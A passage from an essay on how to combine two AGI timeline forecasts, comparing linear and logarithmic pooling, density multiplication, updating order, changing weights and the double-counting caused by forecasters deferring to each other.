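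People who have the same information and make the same errors should report the same forecast, so it is hard to see how their forecasts could differ by a factor of six.

The result of multiplying opinions also depends on which question you apply it to. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), when opinions concern an objective chance, multiplying them in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. In the earlier example, where two people each see a different flip of a coin land heads, multiplying their distributions over the coin's weighting gives the correct 3/4 chance of heads next time. Multiplying their probabilities of heads, which are both 2/3, gives 4/5, which is too high.

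For AGI, the effect is large. The broad pair's forecasters give 50% and 3.3% to AGI by the end of 2030. Multiplying them with the formula above gives 3.3%, because the formula treats 50% as no evidence. Multiplying densities over log time gives 9.8%. Multiplying densities over years gives 28%, because that calculation starts by treating every future year as equally likely, so each forecaster's preference for the earlier years counts as evidence. Easwaran and colleagues offer their rule as a shortcut for people who can't do a full Bayesian calculation, but AGI has no agreed starting point, so people using the shortcut have to choose their own.

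### Is the gap larger than the forecasters' uncertainty allows?

Two forecasters can check whether their stated uncertainties are believable by looking at how far apart they are. Let $X$ be the logarithm of the true waiting time. Each forecaster's centre is $X$ plus an error, and if she is calibrated (and we again assume a flat starting point), the error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The true date cancels when we subtract one centre from the other, so the gap between them depends only on the errors. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, then

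$$\operatorname{sd}(\mu_1-\mu_2)=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{combined}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

The second formula gives the spread the combined forecast should have if both forecasters are calibrated. It equals the product's spread when $\rho = 0$ and the logarithmic pool's when $\rho = 1$.

| Correlation of errors | Combined 80% interval, broad pair | Broad pair's gap, in standard deviations | Chance of a gap at least this large | Confident pair's gap, in standard deviations | Chance of a gap at least this large |
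|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 to 25 years | 1.3 | 1 in 5 | 2.6 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 to 30 years | 1.8 | 1 in 15 | 3.7 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 to 34 years | 2.9 | 1 in 270 | 5.8 | 1 in 150 million |

If errors are independent, two honest forecasters as uncertain as the broad pair would often be this far apart, so their disagreement gives no reason to widen the compromise. The confident pair's gap does give a reason, since at least one of those forecasters is probably overconfident.

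But errors in AGI forecasts are unlikely to be independent, because forecasters read the same papers and benchmark results and are exposed to the same surprises. Ord mentions that by 2035 an AI investment bubble may have burst, or China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its main source of chips. Either event might delay AGI and make both forecasts too early. Shared surprises account for part of each forecaster's uncertainty, but they can't explain why the two disagree. The more of their uncertainty the forecasters share, the more strongly a given gap between their forecasts suggests overconfidence. At a correlation of 0.8, even the broad pair looks overconfident.

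People who share all their evidence can still make separate mistakes in interpreting it. Easwaran and colleagues illustrate this with two meteorologists who study the same data. Both know that the data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, and each is 75% sure she can tell which. If both lean toward 60%, each initially gives rain a 55% probability. Their agreement makes them 90% sure that they have read the data correctly, which raises the probability of rain to 58%. Agreement from more meteorologists could not raise the probability above 60%, because the data support no higher chance. Similarly, two AGI forecasters who compare notes can reduce their errors in interpreting the evidence, but not the uncertainty that would remain if they interpreted it perfectly.

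When the gap is too large to be explained by chance, the stated spreads need correcting. A rough correction is to enlarge both forecasters' $\sigma$ until the gap is one standard deviation, and then combine the forecasts. For the confident pair, with independent errors, this raises each forecaster's $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1.30 and gives the combined forecast a $\sigma$ of 0.92. That is nearly double what either forecaster stated, so here the compromise should be wider than either forecast. The combined interval becomes 3.1 to 32 years, close to the linear pool's 2.6 to 38. But one gap is a poor measure of overconfidence, and the result is very sensitive to the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the same correction gives 1.3 to 76 years.

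Ord and Kokotajlo pass the test easily. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from about 1 to 25 years and Ord's from 3 to 100, which correspond to log standard deviations of about 1.3 and 1.4. Counting in whole years from 2026, their median waits are 4 and 12 years, a factor of 3. That gap is about 0.6 standard deviations if their errors are independent, and 1.3 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. These figures are approximate because the two forecast slightly different milestones. Still, their disagreement is not evidence that either is too confident, so a compromise between them needs a different median much more than it needs extra width.

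### Rival models and considered judgements

Jaime Sevilla bases his reply to Ord's gamble on a rule of thumb about where forecasts come from. He takes the geometric mean of odds by default, for experts' considered judgements, and the ordinary average for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* gives the example of someone who calculates one AI timeline assuming that the technology will come from methods like those behind today's language models, and another assuming that it will come from emulated minds. His rule makes the compromise wider for rival models and leaves the width roughly the same for considered judgements.

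A commenter objected that assumptions can be more or less exclusive, and that a person's judgement is itself a kind of model. Sevilla speculated in reply that the choice of average depends on how much people's information differs. On this view, the geometric mean suits forecasts that opaquely blend many independent sources, and the ordinary average suits models that divide the possibilities between them without overlap.

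This is a better criterion than the labels "model" and "judgement", but it doesn't fully justify the geometric mean. If the forecasters have separate information, their forecasts should be multiplied, and the geometric mean is not narrow enough. If they have nearly the same information, a large gap between their forecasts needs some other explanation, and Sevilla's rule doesn't check for one. If the rule treated the confident pair as two considered judgements, it would give a narrow forecast centred on 2036, even though the size of the gap suggests that at least one of them is overconfident.

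The choice of rule also matters less than it seems if the forecasters have already taken the alternatives into account. Suppose two forecasters each think either of the confident pair's models could be right. One gives the short-timeline model 80% and the long-timeline model 20%, and the other does the reverse. Their linear pool gives AGI a 19% chance of arriving from 2033 to 2042, and their logarithmic pool gives 21%. When each forecaster held only one of the models, the logarithmic pool gave 67%. Giving the other person's model 20% is therefore enough to stop the logarithmic pool from putting most of its probability in the years between the two forecasts.

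So the default rule is a poor fit for the confident pair. A forecaster who gives a respected peer's median date a chance of 1 in 8,000 has probably reported only what her own model implies, leaving out the chance that the model is wrong. It would be worth asking her how large that chance is before choosing a formula.

Sevilla makes a related point in reply to a question about extinction risk, where several curves fit the same data but imply very different chances of a catastrophe. He would take the ordinary average because it shows that most of the uncertainty comes from the possibility of a fat tail, and that ruling out a fat tail is the priority. For the confident pair, most of the linear pool's spread comes from not knowing which forecaster is right, so research that helps decide between their models would narrow the forecast more than research that refines either one.

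### Keeping both forecasts

The forecasters could also keep their distributions separate. Philosophers call a belief imprecise when it consists of a set of probabilities rather than a single number. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler recommend imprecise beliefs as a response to peer disagreement and judge the alternatives by two principles.

Under the first principle, a resolution shouldn't fall outside the range of views the peers expressed. Linear pooling always satisfies this, but multiplication and logarithmic pooling of whole distributions don't. For the confident pair, logarithmic pooling gives a 67% chance that AGI arrives in a decade that both forecasters consider unlikely. But under the same principle, the doctor couldn't become more than 97% sure after her colleague agrees with her. The principle is reasonable for peers who share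 their evidence, but much too strict for peers who don't.

Under the second principle, if all the peers consider one fact irrelevant to another, it should also be irrelevant in the resolution. Easwaran and colleagues give an example in which averaging violates this principle. One person thinks that each of two coins has a 1/3 chance of landing heads, another thinks 2/3, and both think the flips are independent. After they average their probabilities for the four possible results, seeing the first coin land heads raises the chance of heads on the second from 1/2 to 5/9. Elkin and Wheeler cite such results as an objection to the standard Bayesian methods. Someone who thinks that one of the two people is right would not object, because the first flip is evidence about which one.

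For the broad pair, an imprecise forecast would put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 between 3.3% and 50%. This range shows the disagreement and avoids stating a probability of 26.7%, which neither forecaster believed. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise probability in epistemology*, accepts imprecise beliefs as a response to disagreement but finds that they have shortcomings when people need to learn from experience.

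Such ranges also often fail to settle decisions. The \$20 million precaution against a \$100 million loss is worth buying if AGI by the end of 2030 is at least 20% likely, and the range from 3.3% to 50% extends both above and below that. The planner therefore needs a further rule, such as judging each choice by its worst expected result. Going without the precaution has an expected cost of up to \$50 million, while buying it costs \$20 million, so she buys it. She would do the same at any price below \$50 million, so she is following the short-timeline forecaster completely. The same rule would make her value an investment that paid out only if AGI arrived by the end of 2030 using the long-timeline forecaster's 3.3%.

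## Does the compromise hold as time passes and forecasters respond to each other?

In January 2027, the broad pair's linear and logarithmic pools both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. Suppose four years then pass without AGI. The short-timeline forecaster had given this outcome a 50% chance, and the long-timeline forecaster 97%. Their new compromise can depend on whether they combine their forecasts before or after accounting for those four years.

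### Four years without AGI

Working alone, each forecaster drops the dates that have passed and rescales her remaining probability to total one. Her new chance of AGI by the end of 2036, ten years after the start of 2027, is

$$\frac{F(10)-F(4)}{1-F(4)}.$$

This is $(82.0-50.0)/50.0$, or 64%, for the short-timeline forecaster and $(18.0-3.3)/96.7$, or 15%, for the long-timeline forecaster. If they now average these with equal weights, they get 40%.

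If they had already adopted the linear pool in 2027, they would have a shared forecast to update. It gave a 26.7% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and 50.0% by the end of 2036, so if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the probability that it arrives by the end of 2036 is $(50.0-26.7)/73.3$, or 32%.

The two answers differ because updating the pool changes the weights. Multiplying each forecast's initial 50% weight by the chance it gave to four years without AGI leaves 25.0% for the short-timeline forecast and 48.3% for the long-timeline one. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the weights are 34% and 66%. Averaging the forecasters' separate answers of 64% and 15% with these weights gives 32% again.

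The logarithmic pool gives 39% in either order. If the forecasters pool first, they update a lognormal with a median of 10 years, which gives $(50.0-18.0)/82.0$. If they update first, they pool these densities for dates after 2030:

$$\sqrt{\frac{f_1(t)}{0.500}\times\frac{f_2(t)}{0.967}}.$$

Each density is divided by a number that is the same at every date, so both numbers cancel when the forecasters rescale the curve. This removes the only record of which forecaster had expected the four years to pass without AGI.

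| Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, if it has not arrived by the end of 2030 | Broad pair, pool then update | Broad pair, update then pool | Confident pair, pool then update | Confident pair, update then pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 32% | 40% | 33% | 48% |
| Logarithmic pool | 39% | 39% | 48% | 48% |
| Date-by-date odds pool | 41% | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| Quantile averaging | 28% | 27% | 22% | 17% |

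The order of averaging and updating also affects the median. If the forecasters update the broad pair's linear pool after four years without AGI, its median moves from the end of 2036 to late 2043, a delay of almost seven years. If they update separately and then average with equal weight, the median is early 2040.

### External Bayesianity

A pooling method is externally Bayesian if pooling forecasts before or after updating on new evidence gives the same result. The name comes from RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, which proposes that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of one person who follows Bayes' rule. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula with this property.

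The theorem applies when the forecasters agree on the likelihood, meaning how probable the evidence would be under each possible answer. They agree completely when the evidence is that AGI has not yet arrived. Both accept that AGI won't exist at the end of 2030 if it arrives in 2035, and that it will if it arrives in 2029.

The date-by-date odds pool fails the test because it treats "AGI by the end of 2036" as a yes-or-no question. If the answer is yes, the short-timeline forecaster puts the chance of getting through 2030 without AGI at 39%, and the long-timeline forecaster puts it at 81%. They disagree about this likelihood, so the order matters.

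People also disagree about the likelihood of most other evidence about AI. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland both raised their estimates of how quickly AI's coding abilities are growing, partly because the research organisation METR had published new measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. According to the AI Futures Project, both had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

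The logarithmic pool also gives too little weight to evidence that only one forecaster has. Suppose the short-timeline forecaster learns something inside an AI company that quadruples her odds of AGI arriving in 2032 rather than 2045. With equal weights, the pool takes the square root of that factor, so its odds only double. If the other forecaster trusted the discovery and made the same update, the pool's odds would quadruple.

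### Wilson's coin

In *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009), philosopher Alastair Wilson argues that the order problem counts against equal weight itself. He imagines two peers who know that a coin either is fair or always lands heads. One thinks there is an 80% chance that it is biased, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. The coin then lands heads.

If they average first, they start from 50% and the flip raises this to 67%. If they update first, they reach 89% and 33%, which average to 61%. The gap grows with the disagreement. If they started at 99% and 1%, averaging first would still give 67%, but updating first would give 51%. The order also matters when the linear pool is used for AGI forecasts, changing the result by 8 percentage points for the broad pair and 15 for the confident pair.

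Wilson says we might learn to live with this, but that sometimes there is no order to follow. A person could learn the result of the flip and her peer's opinion at the same moment. A disagreement can also be evidence about the question in dispute, for example when two people differ over how many things they disagree about. Wilson considers always doing one step first, or averaging the results of both orders, but finds both fixes ad hoc unless there is an independent reason for them.

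The objection applies to averaging, which Wilson thinks Elga is committed to when people regard each other as peers on every relevant question. Wilson reads Elga's official rule as ordinary Bayesian updating on the circumstances of the disagreement. A person who could follow that rule in full would have no order problem. Forecasters have one because they average instead of doing the full calculation.

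Averaging again after the evidence comes in also makes the forecasters inconsistent over time. In 2027, the broad pair's linear pool implies a 32% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. But if the forecasters plan to average their separate updates in 2031, they already know they will then say 40%. Someone could pay them 32 cents for a bet that pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2036, with the bet cancelled and the 32 cents refunded if it arrives by the end of 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, the buyer could sell the bet back in 2031 for 40 cents. The forecasters would lose 8 cents in that case and break even otherwise.

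### Should the weights stay equal?

Mennen thinks external Bayesianity is a bad property for any method that treats experts alike. If two experts gave different probabilities to an event that then happened, the event is evidence about the experts, and continuing to treat them alike ignores it. If one expert thought the event twice as likely as the other did, and one of their models is right, the first expert's model is now twice as credible relative to the second's than before, and its weight should rise accordingly.

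This answers Wilson's example too. The peer who was 80% sure of the bias had given heads a 90% chance, and the other had given it 60%, so after the flip their weights should be 60% and 40%. The weighted average of their updated probabilities of bias, 89% and 33%, is 67%, the same as when they average first. The linear pool therefore gives the same answer whether the peers average before or after the flip, as long as the weights are updated on the evidence. Learning everything at once causes no problem either.

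Sevilla wasn't sure he followed this argument. He agreed that evidence about the experts should change their weights, but thought pooling their forecasts didn't supply any. Mennen replied that the evidence comes from the event the experts had forecast, not from the pooling. Changing the weights is a drawback for Sevilla's side, because a logarithmic pool whose weights change with the evidence is no longer externally Bayesian. For the broad pair, weights of 34% and 66% lower the logarithmic pool's result from 39% to 31%, so most of its difference from the linear pool's 32% came from keeping the weights equal.

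Whether the forecasters can still get equal weight in 2031 depends on why they got it in 2027. If the reason was that their models were equally likely to be right, it no longer holds. Someone who gives the same two models equal weight in 2031 must think that the short-timeline model deserved 66% of the weight in 2027. An analyst who averages updated forecasts with equal weight every January makes a new assumption of this kind each year.

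Equal weighting can survive as time passes if it meant that the forecasters were equally accurate judges, each making errors of a known size. For example, two thermometers of the same make might read 72 and 75 degrees before you learn that the temperature is above 74. The first was further off this time, but one of them was bound to be. You can combine the readings, rule out temperatures of 74 or less, and still trust both thermometers equally tomorrow. The logarithmic pool treats timeline forecasts in roughly this way.

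Four years without AGI is weak evidence. The short-timeline forecaster had given that outcome a 50% chance, and it favours the long-timeline forecast by slightly less than 2 to 1. Ten years without AGI would be much stronger evidence, reducing the short-timeline forecast's weight to 18% for the broad pair and 3% for the confident pair.

Other evidence could outweigh the fact that AGI has not arrived. Suppose the short-timeline forecaster gave an 80% chance that, if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2030, AI systems would at least have passed some earlier milestone, and the long-timeline forecaster gave 20%. If the systems had passed it by then, the short-timeline forecaster's weight would rise from 34% to 67%, even though her median date had passed.

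The AI Futures Project has begun to keep such a record. In August it graded the predictions in *AI 2027* and estimated that progress had gone at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to account for this. The project also found misses, including a predicted national push by China to consolidate its AI projects, which does not seem to have happened. But the project graded its own predictions, and readers can't use the grades to decide how much weight a rival forecaster deserves unless the rival also gave probabilities for the same milestones.

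### Why the pooled yearly chance falls

The changing weights are easiest to see when each forecaster gives AGI a constant yearly chance of arriving. A yearly chance of 15.9% gives a median of 4 years, and one of 2.7% gives a median of 25 years. Neither forecaster changes her yearly figure, but the linear pool's figure falls as the years pass without AGI.

| Years without AGI | Weight on the 15.9% forecast | Weight on the 2.7% forecast | Pooled chance for the next year |
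|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 36% | 64% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 19% | 81% | 5.2% |
| 25 | 3% | 97% | 3.1% |

Sevilla found it puzzling that averaging two forecasts with constant rates didn't produce another constant-rate forecast. Mennen replied that it shouldn't, because each year without the event is evidence for the lower rate, as in Ord's example of the institution. Mennen added that a constant rate suits a mechanism people understand well, in which case experts shouldn't disagree about the rate. If the rate is uncertain, a good expert's own forecast should already have a yearly chance that falls over time.

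Someone who kept using the first year's 9.3% would give AGI a 91% chance of arriving within 25 years, while the linear pool gives 74%. The logarithmic pool of these two forecasts, unlike the linear pool, has a constant rate of about 9.6% a year. It would still give 9.6% for the next year after 25 years without AGI, although the forecaster with the higher rate had given such a long wait only a 1.3% chance. If one of the two rates is right, 9.6% is far too high by then, because the long wait is strong evidence for the lower rate.

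The forecasts in the broad pair don't have constant rates, but the same thing happens. Their linear pool gives AGI a 7.4% chance of arriving in 2031 if it hasn't arrived before then, and a 5.0% chance of arriving in 2037 if it still hasn't arrived. An analyst who restored equal weights each time would give 9.9% and 8.2%.

### Counting one opinion twice

Forecasters also learn from each other. Suppose that the short-timeline forecaster respects the long-timeline forecaster and has already given her view a third of the weight. Her published chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then not 50% but

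$$\tfrac23\times 50\%+\tfrac13\times 3.3\% = 34.4\%.$$

An analyst who doesn't know this averages 34.4% with the long-timeline forecaster's 3.3% and gets 19%, whereas equal weights on the original forecasts would give 27%. This supposedly equal average gives the long-timeline view two thirds of the weight and moves the pooled median from the end of 2036 to late 2041.

The error comes from one forecaster deferring more than the other. If each had given the other's forecast a third of the weight, they would publish 34.4% and 18.9%, and the ordinary average would still be 27%. But the date-by-date odds pool would rise from 16% to 26%, because partial deference would remove the low probability that had pulled it down.

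Kokotajlo defers in this way in the August update. Surveys of Anthropic employees suggest that coding uplift, measured as the amount above 1, doubles about every 3.5 months, after correcting for one model that was ahead of the trend. The AI Futures Project explains that Kokotajlo's median doubling time is 5 months because he is "partly deferring" to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who sense that growth is slower. In the simple version of his model, using 5 months instead of 3.5 delays the Automated Coder by about six months.

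Averaging Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice. The effect is probably modest, since this is one parameter among several. But adding more forecasters may not help much. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2023 forecast is part of Ord's suggested mixture, has since said she defers heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers with similar hands-on experience. A pool of all four would count Greenblatt's view at least three times.

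Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspects that many people treat each other's timelines as independent when everything they know comes from the same ten or so people. They would then hear the same views repeatedly and become too sure of them, and groups who talk to each other a lot would converge without good reason. Clarke hasn't measured how common this is, but recommends that forecasters say whom they are deferring to and how, instead of just giving a median. That advice is sensible whether or not the suspicion is right.

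An analyst who knows how much a forecaster deferred can reverse the calculation. If the published probability is $G$, the share given to the peer is $d$ and the peer's probability is $F_2$, the original was

$$F_1=\frac{G-d\,F_2}{1-d}.$$

With $G$ at 34.4% and $d$ at one third, this gives 50%. If the analyst wrongly guesses one half for $d$, it gives 66%. Because a moderate error in $d$ produces a large error in the result, it is much better to ask for the original forecast.

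Greenblatt usually states probabilities closer to the view he held before deferring to others, to avoid what he calls deference cascades. He says this view is hard to fully separate from other people's because he formed it by talking to many of them. Forecasters should make their own plans using the estimate that takes other people's views into account, but also publish their estimate from before deference for use in pooling.

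### If both sides keep conciliating

If two forecasters adopt the linear pool at the same time, they then hold the same forecast, and averaging again changes nothing. If each moves only part of the way in each round, they converge on it more slowly. For example, when each gives the other's forecast a third of the weight in every round, the gap between them shrinks by two thirds each time and the midpoint stays the same.

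The result changes if they take turns. Suppose the short-timeline forecaster goes first and adopts an equal average of the two forecasts. The long-timeline forecaster then averages her own forecast with that new one, so her updated forecast is three quarters her original view and one quarter the original short-timeline view. If they continue, they converge on a forecast that gives the original short-timeline view only a third of the weight.

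| Who averages | Short-timeline forecast's final weight | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 50% | 27% |
| In turns, long-timeline forecaster first | 67% | 34% |
| In turns, short-timeline forecaster first | 33% | 19% |
| Only the short-timeline forecaster, repeatedly | 0% | 3% |

Whoever moves first loses influence, even though both forecasters follow the same rule and regard each other as equals. A forecaster who keeps averaging with a peer who never moves eventually adopts that peer's forecast. Her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 27%, then 15%, then 9%, though neither of them has learned anything new about AI. She already took her peer's opinion into account the first time she averaged, so hearing it again gives her no reason to move further.

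Repetition is even more damaging when forecasters multiply their densities, as they should when they have separate evidence. Each time they repeat the multiplication, they treat their own agreement as new evidence. The first multiplication gives the broad pair an 80% interval of 4.0 to 25 years. If both adopt that forecast and multiply again, the interval narrows to 5.3 to 19 years, and a third round narrows it to 6.4 to 16.

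The forecasters can avoid all this by keeping their original forecasts on record and combining those once. They will also need the originals in 2031 to check how much probability each of them gave to what had happened by then.
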